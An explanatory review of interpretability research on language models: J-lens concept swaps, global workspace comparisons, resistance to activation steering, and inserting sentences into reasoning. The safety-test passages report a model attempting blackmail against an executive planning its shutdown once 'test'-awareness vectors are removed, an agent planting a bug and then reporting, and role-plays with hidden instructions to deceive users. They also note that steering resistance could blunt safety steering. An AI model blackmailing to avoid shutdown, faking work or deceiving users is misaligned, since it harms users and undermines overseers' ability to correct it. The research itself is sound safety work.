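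Several results fit this explanation. The effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters, which makes sophisticated self-control unlikely. Offering a reward works much like giving a command, which makes sense if both mark a topic as important. In Gemma 3 27B, the concept was strongest at words like "the" and "of", where the model could plausibly have written the concept next. Kowalski and colleagues also found the strongest effect on such words and on punctuation. They suggest that these tokens leave more room for other information, which may better explain the effect on punctuation.

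Tagging alone doesn't explain how a model gets from "nine" to "seven", or how it strengthens a concept only at the end of a sentence. Another possibility is that the model stores a description of its task, such as "side topic: bread, strength: 3, place: end", and uses it while writing. This would be ordinary instruction following, like following an instruction to answer in French. This explanation fits the appearance of words like "thinking" in the lens, and the finding that "imagine this is Python" adds a label without changing how the model represents the code. It would also complicate the search for a residue, because a model might store "avoid bread" in a different direction from "bread", where a concept vector for bread wouldn't detect it.

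To show deliberate control, an experiment has to avoid naming a concept that the model could tag or store. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, adapted a method from neuroscience in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their version works like this:

1. The instructions ask the model to repeat one sentence at every turn and to make a score as high, or as low, as possible.
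2. The experimenters prefill the sentence each time, so the model can't affect the score by choosing different words.
3. They compute the score from the model's internal vectors, in most cases using a measurement with no obvious meaning, and show it to the model.
4. After 30 turns, they compare the sessions with high and low goals. They also run control sessions with random scores, because the vectors change anyway as the conversation gets longer.

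Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the scores for the two goals differed by up to 2 points, on a scale where ordinary sentences span about 100 points. This difference was statistically significant.

When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts when those models processed them. Gemma had probably learned which sentences score well, which doesn't require access to its own internal vectors. Ji-An and colleagues had earlier reported that models can control their internal vectors, and Aoki and colleagues had objected that the models could have learned the pattern from the examples in the prompt. The new result makes that objection more plausible without proving it.

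Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B succeed in the feedback test but score only 0.136 and 0.249 on Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, which tests how well models follow instructions about what to think about. Qwen3.5-9B has the third-highest score on that benchmark, 0.456, but showed no control with feedback. With so few models this could be chance, but it suggests that following an instruction to think about bread is a different ability from steering an arbitrary internal measurement.

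Blocking attention could help distinguish tagging from a stored task. An experimenter could prevent every head from attending to the word "bread" in the instruction while the model copies the sentence, but leave the rest of the prompt visible. If the concept disappeared from the copied tokens, this would suggest that the word was tagged. If it remained, the model must have stored it somewhere else before it started writing.

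## Replacing an unspoken intermediate thought to change the answer

The copying tests couldn't show whether a model used a concept for anything, because the concept could be active inside the model while the text stayed the same. A two-step question is a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions spiders. If the model uses a representation of "spider", replacing it with one of "ant" should change the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made this replacement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its answer changed from 8 to 6.

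### How the swap works

They used J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make a model more likely to write a particular token.

1. They apply the J-lens to the middle layers and confirm that "spider" appears there.
2. At every token position, they split the residual stream vector into an amount of the "spider" vector, an amount of the "ant" vector and a remainder. The two amounts are the vector's coordinates.
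3. They exchange the two coordinates and leave the remainder as it was.
4. The later layers continue from the edited vector.

If $V$ holds the two J-lens vectors as columns and $h$ is the residual stream vector, the coordinates are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The edited vector is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$.

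Suppose the "spider" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the residual stream is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The residual stream is then 3 times "spider" plus 1 times "ant", with (0, 0, 5) left over. Swapping the two coefficients and keeping the remainder gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. A plain dot product with "ant" would give 2.8 before the swap, although most of that comes from "spider".

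The swap also works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 follows it with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appears in the J-lens at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

In a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step factual questions and replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the most likely next token in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

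### Does the replacement smuggle in the answer?

The "ant" vector might contain a little of "6", in which case adding it would raise the score of "6" directly, without the model using any facts about ants. To test this, the researchers applied the swap at different depths and compared it with swapping the answers themselves. If "ant" worked only by carrying "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials), which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

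This control did not hold up in a smaller open-weight model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three responses invited by Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers somewhat, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. A model could then reach Paris by combining a general concept of "French" with the request for a capital, without using France as an intermediate step. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic also failed to replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible experimenter error or a weaker model.

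*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a 52% success rate for two-step swaps in a Qwen model, close to Haiku 4.5's rate. But we can't tell from the success rate alone whether a model took the second step, so the evidence for real two-step reasoning is stronger for Claude than for open-weight models.

In a second control, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of the effect depends on the J-space, the part of the residual stream that a few J-lens vectors can account for. They built a concept vector for each intermediate without using the J-lens. To do this, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then repeated the swap on 90 questions.

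| What they swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. Later layers seem to reconstruct the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, and the model then uses it to produce the answer. The researchers blocked this route by keeping the J-space coordinates at their original values.

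J-lens vectors are by definition directions with a large effect on the output, which gives the J-space some built-in advantage. But the "spider" vector is defined as making the model more likely to write "spider", which doesn't guarantee that it also affects the number of legs the model gives.

### One replacement, several questions

If a model has one shared representation of France, a single edit should change its answers to many questions about France. In Anthropic's example, replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. These prompts name France, so the edit is closer to changing a word in the prompt than to replacing an unspoken thought. The example still shows that several later computations can use the same vector.

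Swapping France and China is also one of the more successful cases. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. Of these, 76 (40%) succeeded, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swaps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a similar success rate of 42% in Qwen. More strength doesn't always help, though. Neuronpedia, which hosts a public demo for open-weight models called *Jacobian Lens*, warns that it is easy to make the intervention too strong in smaller models.

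Most failures came from concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for single number tokens.

### Where the swap does nothing

The same team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model did various tasks.

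| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it does, to French) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer changed to match the swap almost every time, while the last two hardly changed. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be readable inside a model without affecting what the model is currently doing.

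In another test, Sonnet 4.5's count of the characters in a line appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked about it. A model needs this count to break lines at a regular width, but when Sonnet 4.5 was just continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

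Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between automatic and deliberate processing in people, who can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. On their account, dedicated circuits handle well-practiced skills like continuing a text, and the model uses the J-space when it has to report something or use it in a new way.

The Spanish result makes some sense, because continuing a Spanish passage requires Spanish words and grammar, which the passage supplies in plenty, but not the name of the language. The distinction between automatic tasks and those that need the J-space also risks becoming circular, because the researchers suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind a new task will be.

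### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed most of the active concepts instead of replacing one. At each token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the residual stream's component along each. They kept any vector for one of the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion wouldn't simply block the answer.

Removing the J-space over the widest band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed.

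This only partly fits the division between deliberate and automatic tasks. TriviaQA was among the tasks on which performance fell, even though it consists largely of factual questions and the researchers list one-step recall as automatic. In all the unaffected tasks, the model can choose from given options or copy from the text, so the ablation may interfere with producing new words as much as with reasoning.

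Performance on grade-school math dropped much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally. If so, swaps should have less effect on a reasoning model that has already written "spider" in its chain of thought, though they didn't test this.

Removing a concept can also make a model worse at avoiding it. In one example, a passage about croissants and the Louvre implies France, and the model is told to name a different country. According to the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, removing the "France" vector in the earlier part of the middle layers made the model fail about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. A concept that remains active after the instruction "don't think about it" may therefore help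 the model keep the word out of its text.

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens as it read the emails. With the vectors for such words removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It also called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%. Nanda points out that the edit may have just stopped the model from writing in its reasoning that this was a test, and that this omission could have changed what it did next. The experiment shows that the removed vectors affect the model's behavior, but not that an unspoken thought caused the change.

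### Training on a reflection the model never writes

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training, which, unlike the other interventions here, changes the model's parameters.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 works on ten thousand training tasks, and the researchers cut off each attempt at a random turn.
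2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku 4.5 writes a reflection on the task, guided by 20 principles from the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.
4. They delete the principles and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They don't train it on how to continue the task.

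Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test. In one, the model had to write a progress report in each of 27 cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The other used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to raise fees. Another model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

After training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens during these tests. To check whether they mattered, the researchers removed the vectors for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

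| | Original | Trained | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unaffected, so the improvement seems to depend on them. The role-play result is much weaker. Removing them also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model kept about three quarters of its advantage (0.25 points out of 0.33), which must come from something else.

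Nanda likes the method but considers it little evidence for the J-lens account, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested it. The ablation on the planted bugs is more specific evidence, since it ties the change in behavior to particular directions. These results all come from one model and two tests of honesty.

### The comparison with the brain

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialized processes that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to these processes, so a person can talk about it and reason with it.

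Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. A model can report its contents, bring a concept into it on request and use that concept for several purposes, while routine processing bypasses it. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, the J-lens showed "Soccer". After "Soccer" was swapped for "Rugby", the model reported "Rugby". The J-space also has limited capacity, holding only about six words at any time as the model read a list of unrelated words.

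The evidence for broadcasting comes partly from attention heads that copy J-space content from one token position to another. With the top 1% of these heads switched off, the model could report a planted concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.

Their claim is about access consciousness, which means only that information is available for report, reasoning and control of action. They take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

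In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache welcome the comparison and call the swap "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". They developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Their main reservation was about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way a stimulus enters awareness in people. An experiment added after their first draft blended two country names in varying proportions. The representation followed the blend smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the network it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble human ones.

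In the third commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations are especially accessible but doubt that they form a single workspace. The J-lens selects vectors for their influence on later text, so wide influence may be all they have in common. Global workspace theory also requires separate specialized modules for the workspace to connect, and the paper doesn't show that Claude has any. Erik Hoel objects more strongly. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes his argument that the paper drops most requirements for a global workspace except those that come with being able to report something. Nanda takes no strong view on the brain but is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that many circuits can use. The swaps support this narrower claim whether or not the comparison with the brain holds.

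Unlike the brain, where signals loop back through the same circuits and can sustain a thought, a standard transformer passes through each layer once per token, so its layers limit how many silent steps it can take. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. For longer calculations, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Attention partly makes up for the lack of recurrence by retrieving what the model computed at earlier tokens.

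Some experimental models loop through the same layers several times. In two of them, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that two-step swaps succeeded only 29% and 6% of the time. The original concept persisted from one loop to the next but the edit did not, so the low rates don't show that these models lack a shared representation.

The J-lens can also find only single-token concepts, while human thoughts include images, sounds and planned movements. But swaps can work on questions that include images, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found using a related lens. One question showed a flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. On questions like this, replacing the first concept (the country) could redirect the answer, and also replacing the second (the capital) gave better control over it.

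A list of active concepts also leaves out how they relate. "Dog", "cat" and "chase" could all be active without indicating which animal is chasing the other. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space holds this information and found that intervening there did not change how models assigned concepts to roles, although steering along the same directions changed what two of the three models wrote about the roles.

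## Models that return to the question while being pushed off topic

The swap from "spider" to "ant" gave the model a concept that still fit the question. When the concept is irrelevant, the model's text becomes more obviously wrong the longer the model follows it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models off topic at every token. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes stopped and returned to the question while the steering continued. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

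### Probability and body positions

The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and usually has a label describing the text that activates it. The experiment works as follows:

1. The model receives one of 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or how to calculate probability.
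2. The researchers pick a random feature. They exclude the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer to that question, and also features with abstract labels.
3. At every token of the answer, they add the feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$ with strength $b$, so that $h' = h + b\,d$. They set $b$ separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that score 30 out of 100 on average.
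4. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, splits the answer into attempts wherever it finds explicit language about starting over, such as "Wait, that's not right". It scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the irrelevant topic.

McKenzie and colleagues published a transcript in which Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for lists of human body positions. The model first writes that the method depends "on the position of the body" and gives instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how often you feel a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and describes probability as a branch of mathematics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, but the second still mentioned Snell's law, a rule from optics, so the steering was still affecting the text.

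### How often it happens

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all the answers. About half of the restarts therefore helped, though any increase in score counts as a recovery. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and recovered in under 1%.

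Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, and their average score was 90.9. Restarts are therefore a response to the steering. McKenzie and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions computed from Wikipedia article titles. It recovered in 3.6% of those answers, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

The figure of 3.8% understates how often the model recovers after going off topic. First attempts tend to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If each scored either 90 or 0, the average of 26.3 would mean that 29% were on topic, and recoveries would make up about 5% of the rest. The scoring also misses answers that drift back to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to catch these, but it counted some answers that had never gone off topic as recoveries, so they didn't use its scores.

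The comparison between models is complicated by the different depths at which the researchers pushed them. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B at a layer 41% of the way through the network, Llama-3.1-8B at 59% and the two smaller Gemma models at about 62%. They chose the layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because ESR was easier to interpret there, and they suggest that an earlier push leaves more layers to correct it. Gemma-2-27B was pushed at 48% and still rarely recovered, so depth is probably not the whole explanation. Size, model family and training remain possible causes.

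Recovery also requires a push of intermediate strength. A weak push leaves nothing to correct, and a strong one makes the text so repetitive that the model can't produce a coherent second attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues compared ten strengths, recovery peaked slightly below the calibrated level. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because they had only about 226 answers per strength, so the peak rates of 2.7% for restarts and 1.0% for recoveries correspond to about six restarts and two recoveries. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because the strengths weren't adjusted for each feature, so the same push was too strong for some and too weak for others.

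### One added sentence

McKenzie and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic. With this sentence, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and recovered in 14.8%, up from 3.8%.

The instruction to stop and get back on track made the model try again more often, but each correction was no more likely to work. About 47% of restarts led to a better answer, compared with 51% without it. First attempts were no better, so the instruction didn't keep the model on topic in the first place. The judge counts only restarts that the model announces, and the instruction makes the model more likely to announce them, so some of the increase may come from corrections it would otherwise have made silently.

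Other wordings, including "Don't get distracted!" and a sentence that named the boosted feature and told the model to ignore it, helped Llama-3.3-70B less. Telling the model what the distraction was therefore gave no advantage over a general instruction to watch for one. Naming a concept also puts it into the prompt, which was enough to activate the concept in the copying experiments with Claude.

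### What triggers a restart

The model could detect that something is wrong either from the disturbance in its internal vectors or by reading its own text and finding that it doesn't answer the question.

To test the second possibility, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic answers from steered runs and prefilled the first 500 to 2,000 characters. Llama-3.3-70B then continued without any steering. It restarted in 7.0% of cases after 500 characters and in 11.3–13.5% after longer openings, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. (Models can also recover from errors that someone plants in their reasoning.)

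On the same questions, with steering throughout and no prefilling, the model restarted in 2–3% of answers, and only about half of those restarts helped. Steering thus seems to make the model worse at correcting itself. The restart rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because prefilling required long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

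McKenzie and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 preprint that the model restarts when it detects a deviation from expected activation patterns. The prefilling test supports a simpler explanation, and a later summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* accepts that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart.

Models of this kind also rarely report a disturbance when asked about one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added concept vectors to seven open-weight models and asked the models whether anything had been injected. Before special training, Llama 3 70B reported an injection in 1.7% of steered trials, and no model exceeded 8.1%. They added the vector at only one token, which is somewhat harder to notice than steering that continues through a whole answer.

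A second control concerns what happens after the restart. Once an answer contains a few sentences about probability, a model will tend to write more about probability, even if it has no way of resisting the push. McKenzie and colleagues measured this with 447 episodes of ESR:

| Condition, with steering active | Average score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| On-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
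| The model's own text after a correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by 21.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the model's own correction. Ordinary continuation therefore explains about half of the improvement.

The other half could come from a process that counteracts the push, but it could also have less interesting explanations. ESR is defined as successful recovery, so the third row probably leaves out failed corrections, while the second includes every continuation, good or bad. A correction also contains more than on-topic text. In the probability example, the model's statement that the body-position methods "are not real" stays in the text as a warning against returning to them. Prefilling a correction from one answer into another steered answer would show how much such a warning contributes.

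### Switching off 26 features

To look for the internal basis of ESR, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled normal answers so that each followed the wrong question. They found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They switched these features off during steered answers by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream. As a control, they switched off random features that were about equally active. They later repeated the experiment on 20 new questions, because the first test had used the same 38 questions as the feature search.

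| Questions | Features switched off | Restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38 | All 26 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | 26 random ones | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 new | None | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 20 new | All 26 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 new | The 18 more active in mismatched pairs | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 20 new | The 8 more active in matched pairs | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original questions, switching off the 26 features reduced recoveries by about a quarter, from roughly 185 to 137. First attempts scored about the same, so the features seem to affect whether the model restarts rather than how it answers in general. The recovery rate also fell on the new questions, from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers per row, that is a difference of three recoveries.

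McKenzie and colleagues' first name for these features, off-topic detectors, is too simple. Eight were more active when the answer matched the question, and switching off only those eight reduced recoveries at least as much as switching off the other 18. Some have plausible labels, such as hesitation and uncertainty, but others concern document formatting or the acknowledgments sections of academic papers.

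The features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of a self-corrected answer as in answers that were on topic from the start. After the correction, they were still 2.1 times as active. This fits the idea that they respond to off-topic text, but a more useful comparison would be with off-topic answers that the model never corrected. If the features were just as active there, their activity couldn't explain why the model corrects only some answers.

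### Teaching a small model to restart

Llama-3.1-8B almost never restarts an answer on its own, so McKenzie and colleagues trained it to. They used examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, such as an explanation of adding fractions that starts with Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the text from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. They mixed these examples with normal answers, in proportions ranging from 10% to 90%.

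The model restarted more often when its training contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The recovery rate still rose because the model made many more attempts. McKenzie and colleagues report a rate of up to 18.3%, compared with about 0.4% before training and 2.2% with the added sentence about getting back on track.

They take the flat success rate as a sign that genuine self-monitoring may require more than imitating corrections, though they list several other explanations. The results support this interpretation only weakly. When the smaller models did restart, they succeeded about as often as Llama-3.3-70B. The models differed mainly in how often they restarted, which is what the training changed. The training examples also covered the same 38 questions as the test, so the 18.3% may not carry over to new questions.

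### Attention schema theory

McKenzie and colleagues compare ESR to top-down attention in people, in which a goal directs processing away from a distraction. One of them, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, developed attention schema theory, which proposes how the brain controls its attention.

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition between signals in the brain, which both salience and goals can influence. They propose that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of this competition, the attention schema. They compare it to the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. If someone's body schema isn't updated when their hand moves, they may reach too far and knock over a cup. Similarly, a brain that hasn't registered what is holding its attention will have trouble withdrawing that attention.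 According to the theory, the attention schema also leads people to conclude that they have subjective experiences, but the comparison with ESR concerns only control.

The theory predicts that people will control their attention less well when they are unaware of what has drawn it. Graziano and Webb cite an experiment by McCormick in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other side. People could shift their attention away from the cue only if they noticed it. In another experiment, moving dots disrupted a letter task most when people were unaware of the motion.

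Some evidence also comes from artificial systems. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes a program that Wilterson and Graziano trained to track a ball in a noisy scene and catch it with a paddle. The program learned to control its attention only if it had a built-in record of where its attention was and how large an area that attention covered.

McKenzie and colleagues call the parallel with ESR suggestive, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The ball-catching program had an explicit representation of its own attention. Graziano's 2017 article *The Attention Schema Theory* likewise describes the schema as information about what attention does and its constantly changing state. The 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B affect how often the model restarts, but nothing shows that they represent where it attends. The prefilling test also suggests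 that the model can catch many of its mistakes just by reading them.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models trained to detect steering became less resistant to it, the opposite of what we would expect if registering a distraction helped a model control it. They trained models to report injected concepts, and the best one detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. After training, steering toward a wrong answer worked more often in all five models they tested for resistance. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%.

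This test is not decisive because the training also damaged the models, cutting Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on grade-school math from 83% to 13%. The untrained models also often produced gibberish under strong steering, which counts as a failure to steer them, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Still, the result shows that a model can report a disturbance without being able to counteract it.

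### When the steering is meant to help

Developers may want to use activation steering to make a model more honest or less toxic. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model with ESR might also resist this kind of steering, but they tested only steering toward irrelevant topics.

ESR seems less likely to interfere with such steering. An honest or polite answer is still on topic, so it contains nothing like the body positions to trigger a restart. The researchers also excluded abstract features from their experiments because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal, and honesty is a very abstract concept. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives examples in which steering worked on Llama-3.3-70B itself. In one, the model had to lie to win a game, but it confessed when steered.

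Larger models may be harder to steer for reasons unrelated to restarting. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect on larger Llama 2 models, and suspect that the extra computation reduces the added vector's influence. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), steering gave significantly better results in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 32-billion version in 8 of 16 setups, and significantly worse in 2. But V-Steer, another internal intervention, worked well on Llama-3.1-70B.

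The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that anyone relying on steering for safety should prepare for it to fail. It notes that Llama-3.3-70B dates from December 2024 and wasn't a leading model even then. The model's 3.8% recovery rate is weak evidence that steering is already failing. The concern is more reasonable for newer models, especially reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and check their work without being told to. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test any. According to AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, a grant from the UK AI Security Institute is funding further work on ESR.

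McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that ESR could protect a model against malicious steering. That protection would probably be weak, because an attacker who can add a vector at every token can also increase its strength until the model can no longer write a coherent correction. Such strong steering would ruin many of the answers, so it would suit an attacker who wants to disable the model better than one who wants convincing false answers.

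## Inserting sentences into a model's written reasoning

When Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!", those words became part of the text it continued from. Researchers can also insert such a sentence themselves. They pause the model during its chain of thought, append the sentence, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence.

### The same sentence in two places

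In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) watch a model's reasoning for a trigger and append a fixed sentence when the trigger appears. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word like "wait". They mostly use the opening marker, so the fixed sentence usually comes first and the model writes the rest.

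Suppose a user wants a travel itinerary without commas. A reminder in the prompt could be "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." With Thinking Intervention, the reasoning starts with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Both sentences appear in nearly the same place, because the reasoning begins right after the prompt, so the main difference is that the model seems to have written the second one itself.

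The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts in which each of six reasoning models followed every instruction. GPT-4o wrote the reminders. The R1 models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large R1 model.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Reminder in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
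| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.7 points is R1-Qwen-32B's improvement over the plain prompt. Most of that gain comes from restating the instruction, whether in the prompt or in the reasoning. Moving the reminder from the prompt into the reasoning adds only about one point on average, or about five of the roughly 500 prompts, and makes the largest model slightly worse.

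The method helps more when a prompt contains an instruction that the model should ignore. In one example, the task is to summarize meeting notes that include the request "Tell me what a book is primarily made of." R1-Qwen-32B ignored such requests 35% of the time with a plain prompt, 46% with a warning in the prompt, 50% with a warning in the reasoning, and 66% with both. Across the six models, adding the reasoning warning to the prompt warning raised this rate by ten percentage points on average, with little effect on the quality of the main task. But Wu and colleagues didn't try putting two warnings in the prompt, so some of this gain may come from repetition.

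They explain the advantage with attention maps, in which later reasoning attends mostly to earlier reasoning and very little to the prompt. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by raising the attention weights on the reminder in the prompt, as SpotLight does, until they match those on the inserted sentence. If attention is the reason, the two reminders should then work equally well.

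Whether the inserted sentence is in the model's own voice seems to matter surprisingly little. When Wu and colleagues replaced "I am" with "You are" in the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", refusal rates on two safety tests changed by less than four points. In one example, the model briefly continued in the second person and then switched back to "I".

Timing matters more, at least for a single sentence. When R1-Qwen-32B also had a safety reminder in its prompt, it refused about 70% of harmful requests with the sentence at the start of its reasoning and about 50% with the sentence in the middle or at the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs.

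### Searching for a better opening

Wu and colleagues wrote their safety sentence by hand. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPilot*, a different team from the one behind SEKA, search for the opening automatically:

1. A language model writes a first set of openings, such as "Ok, let's think concisely."
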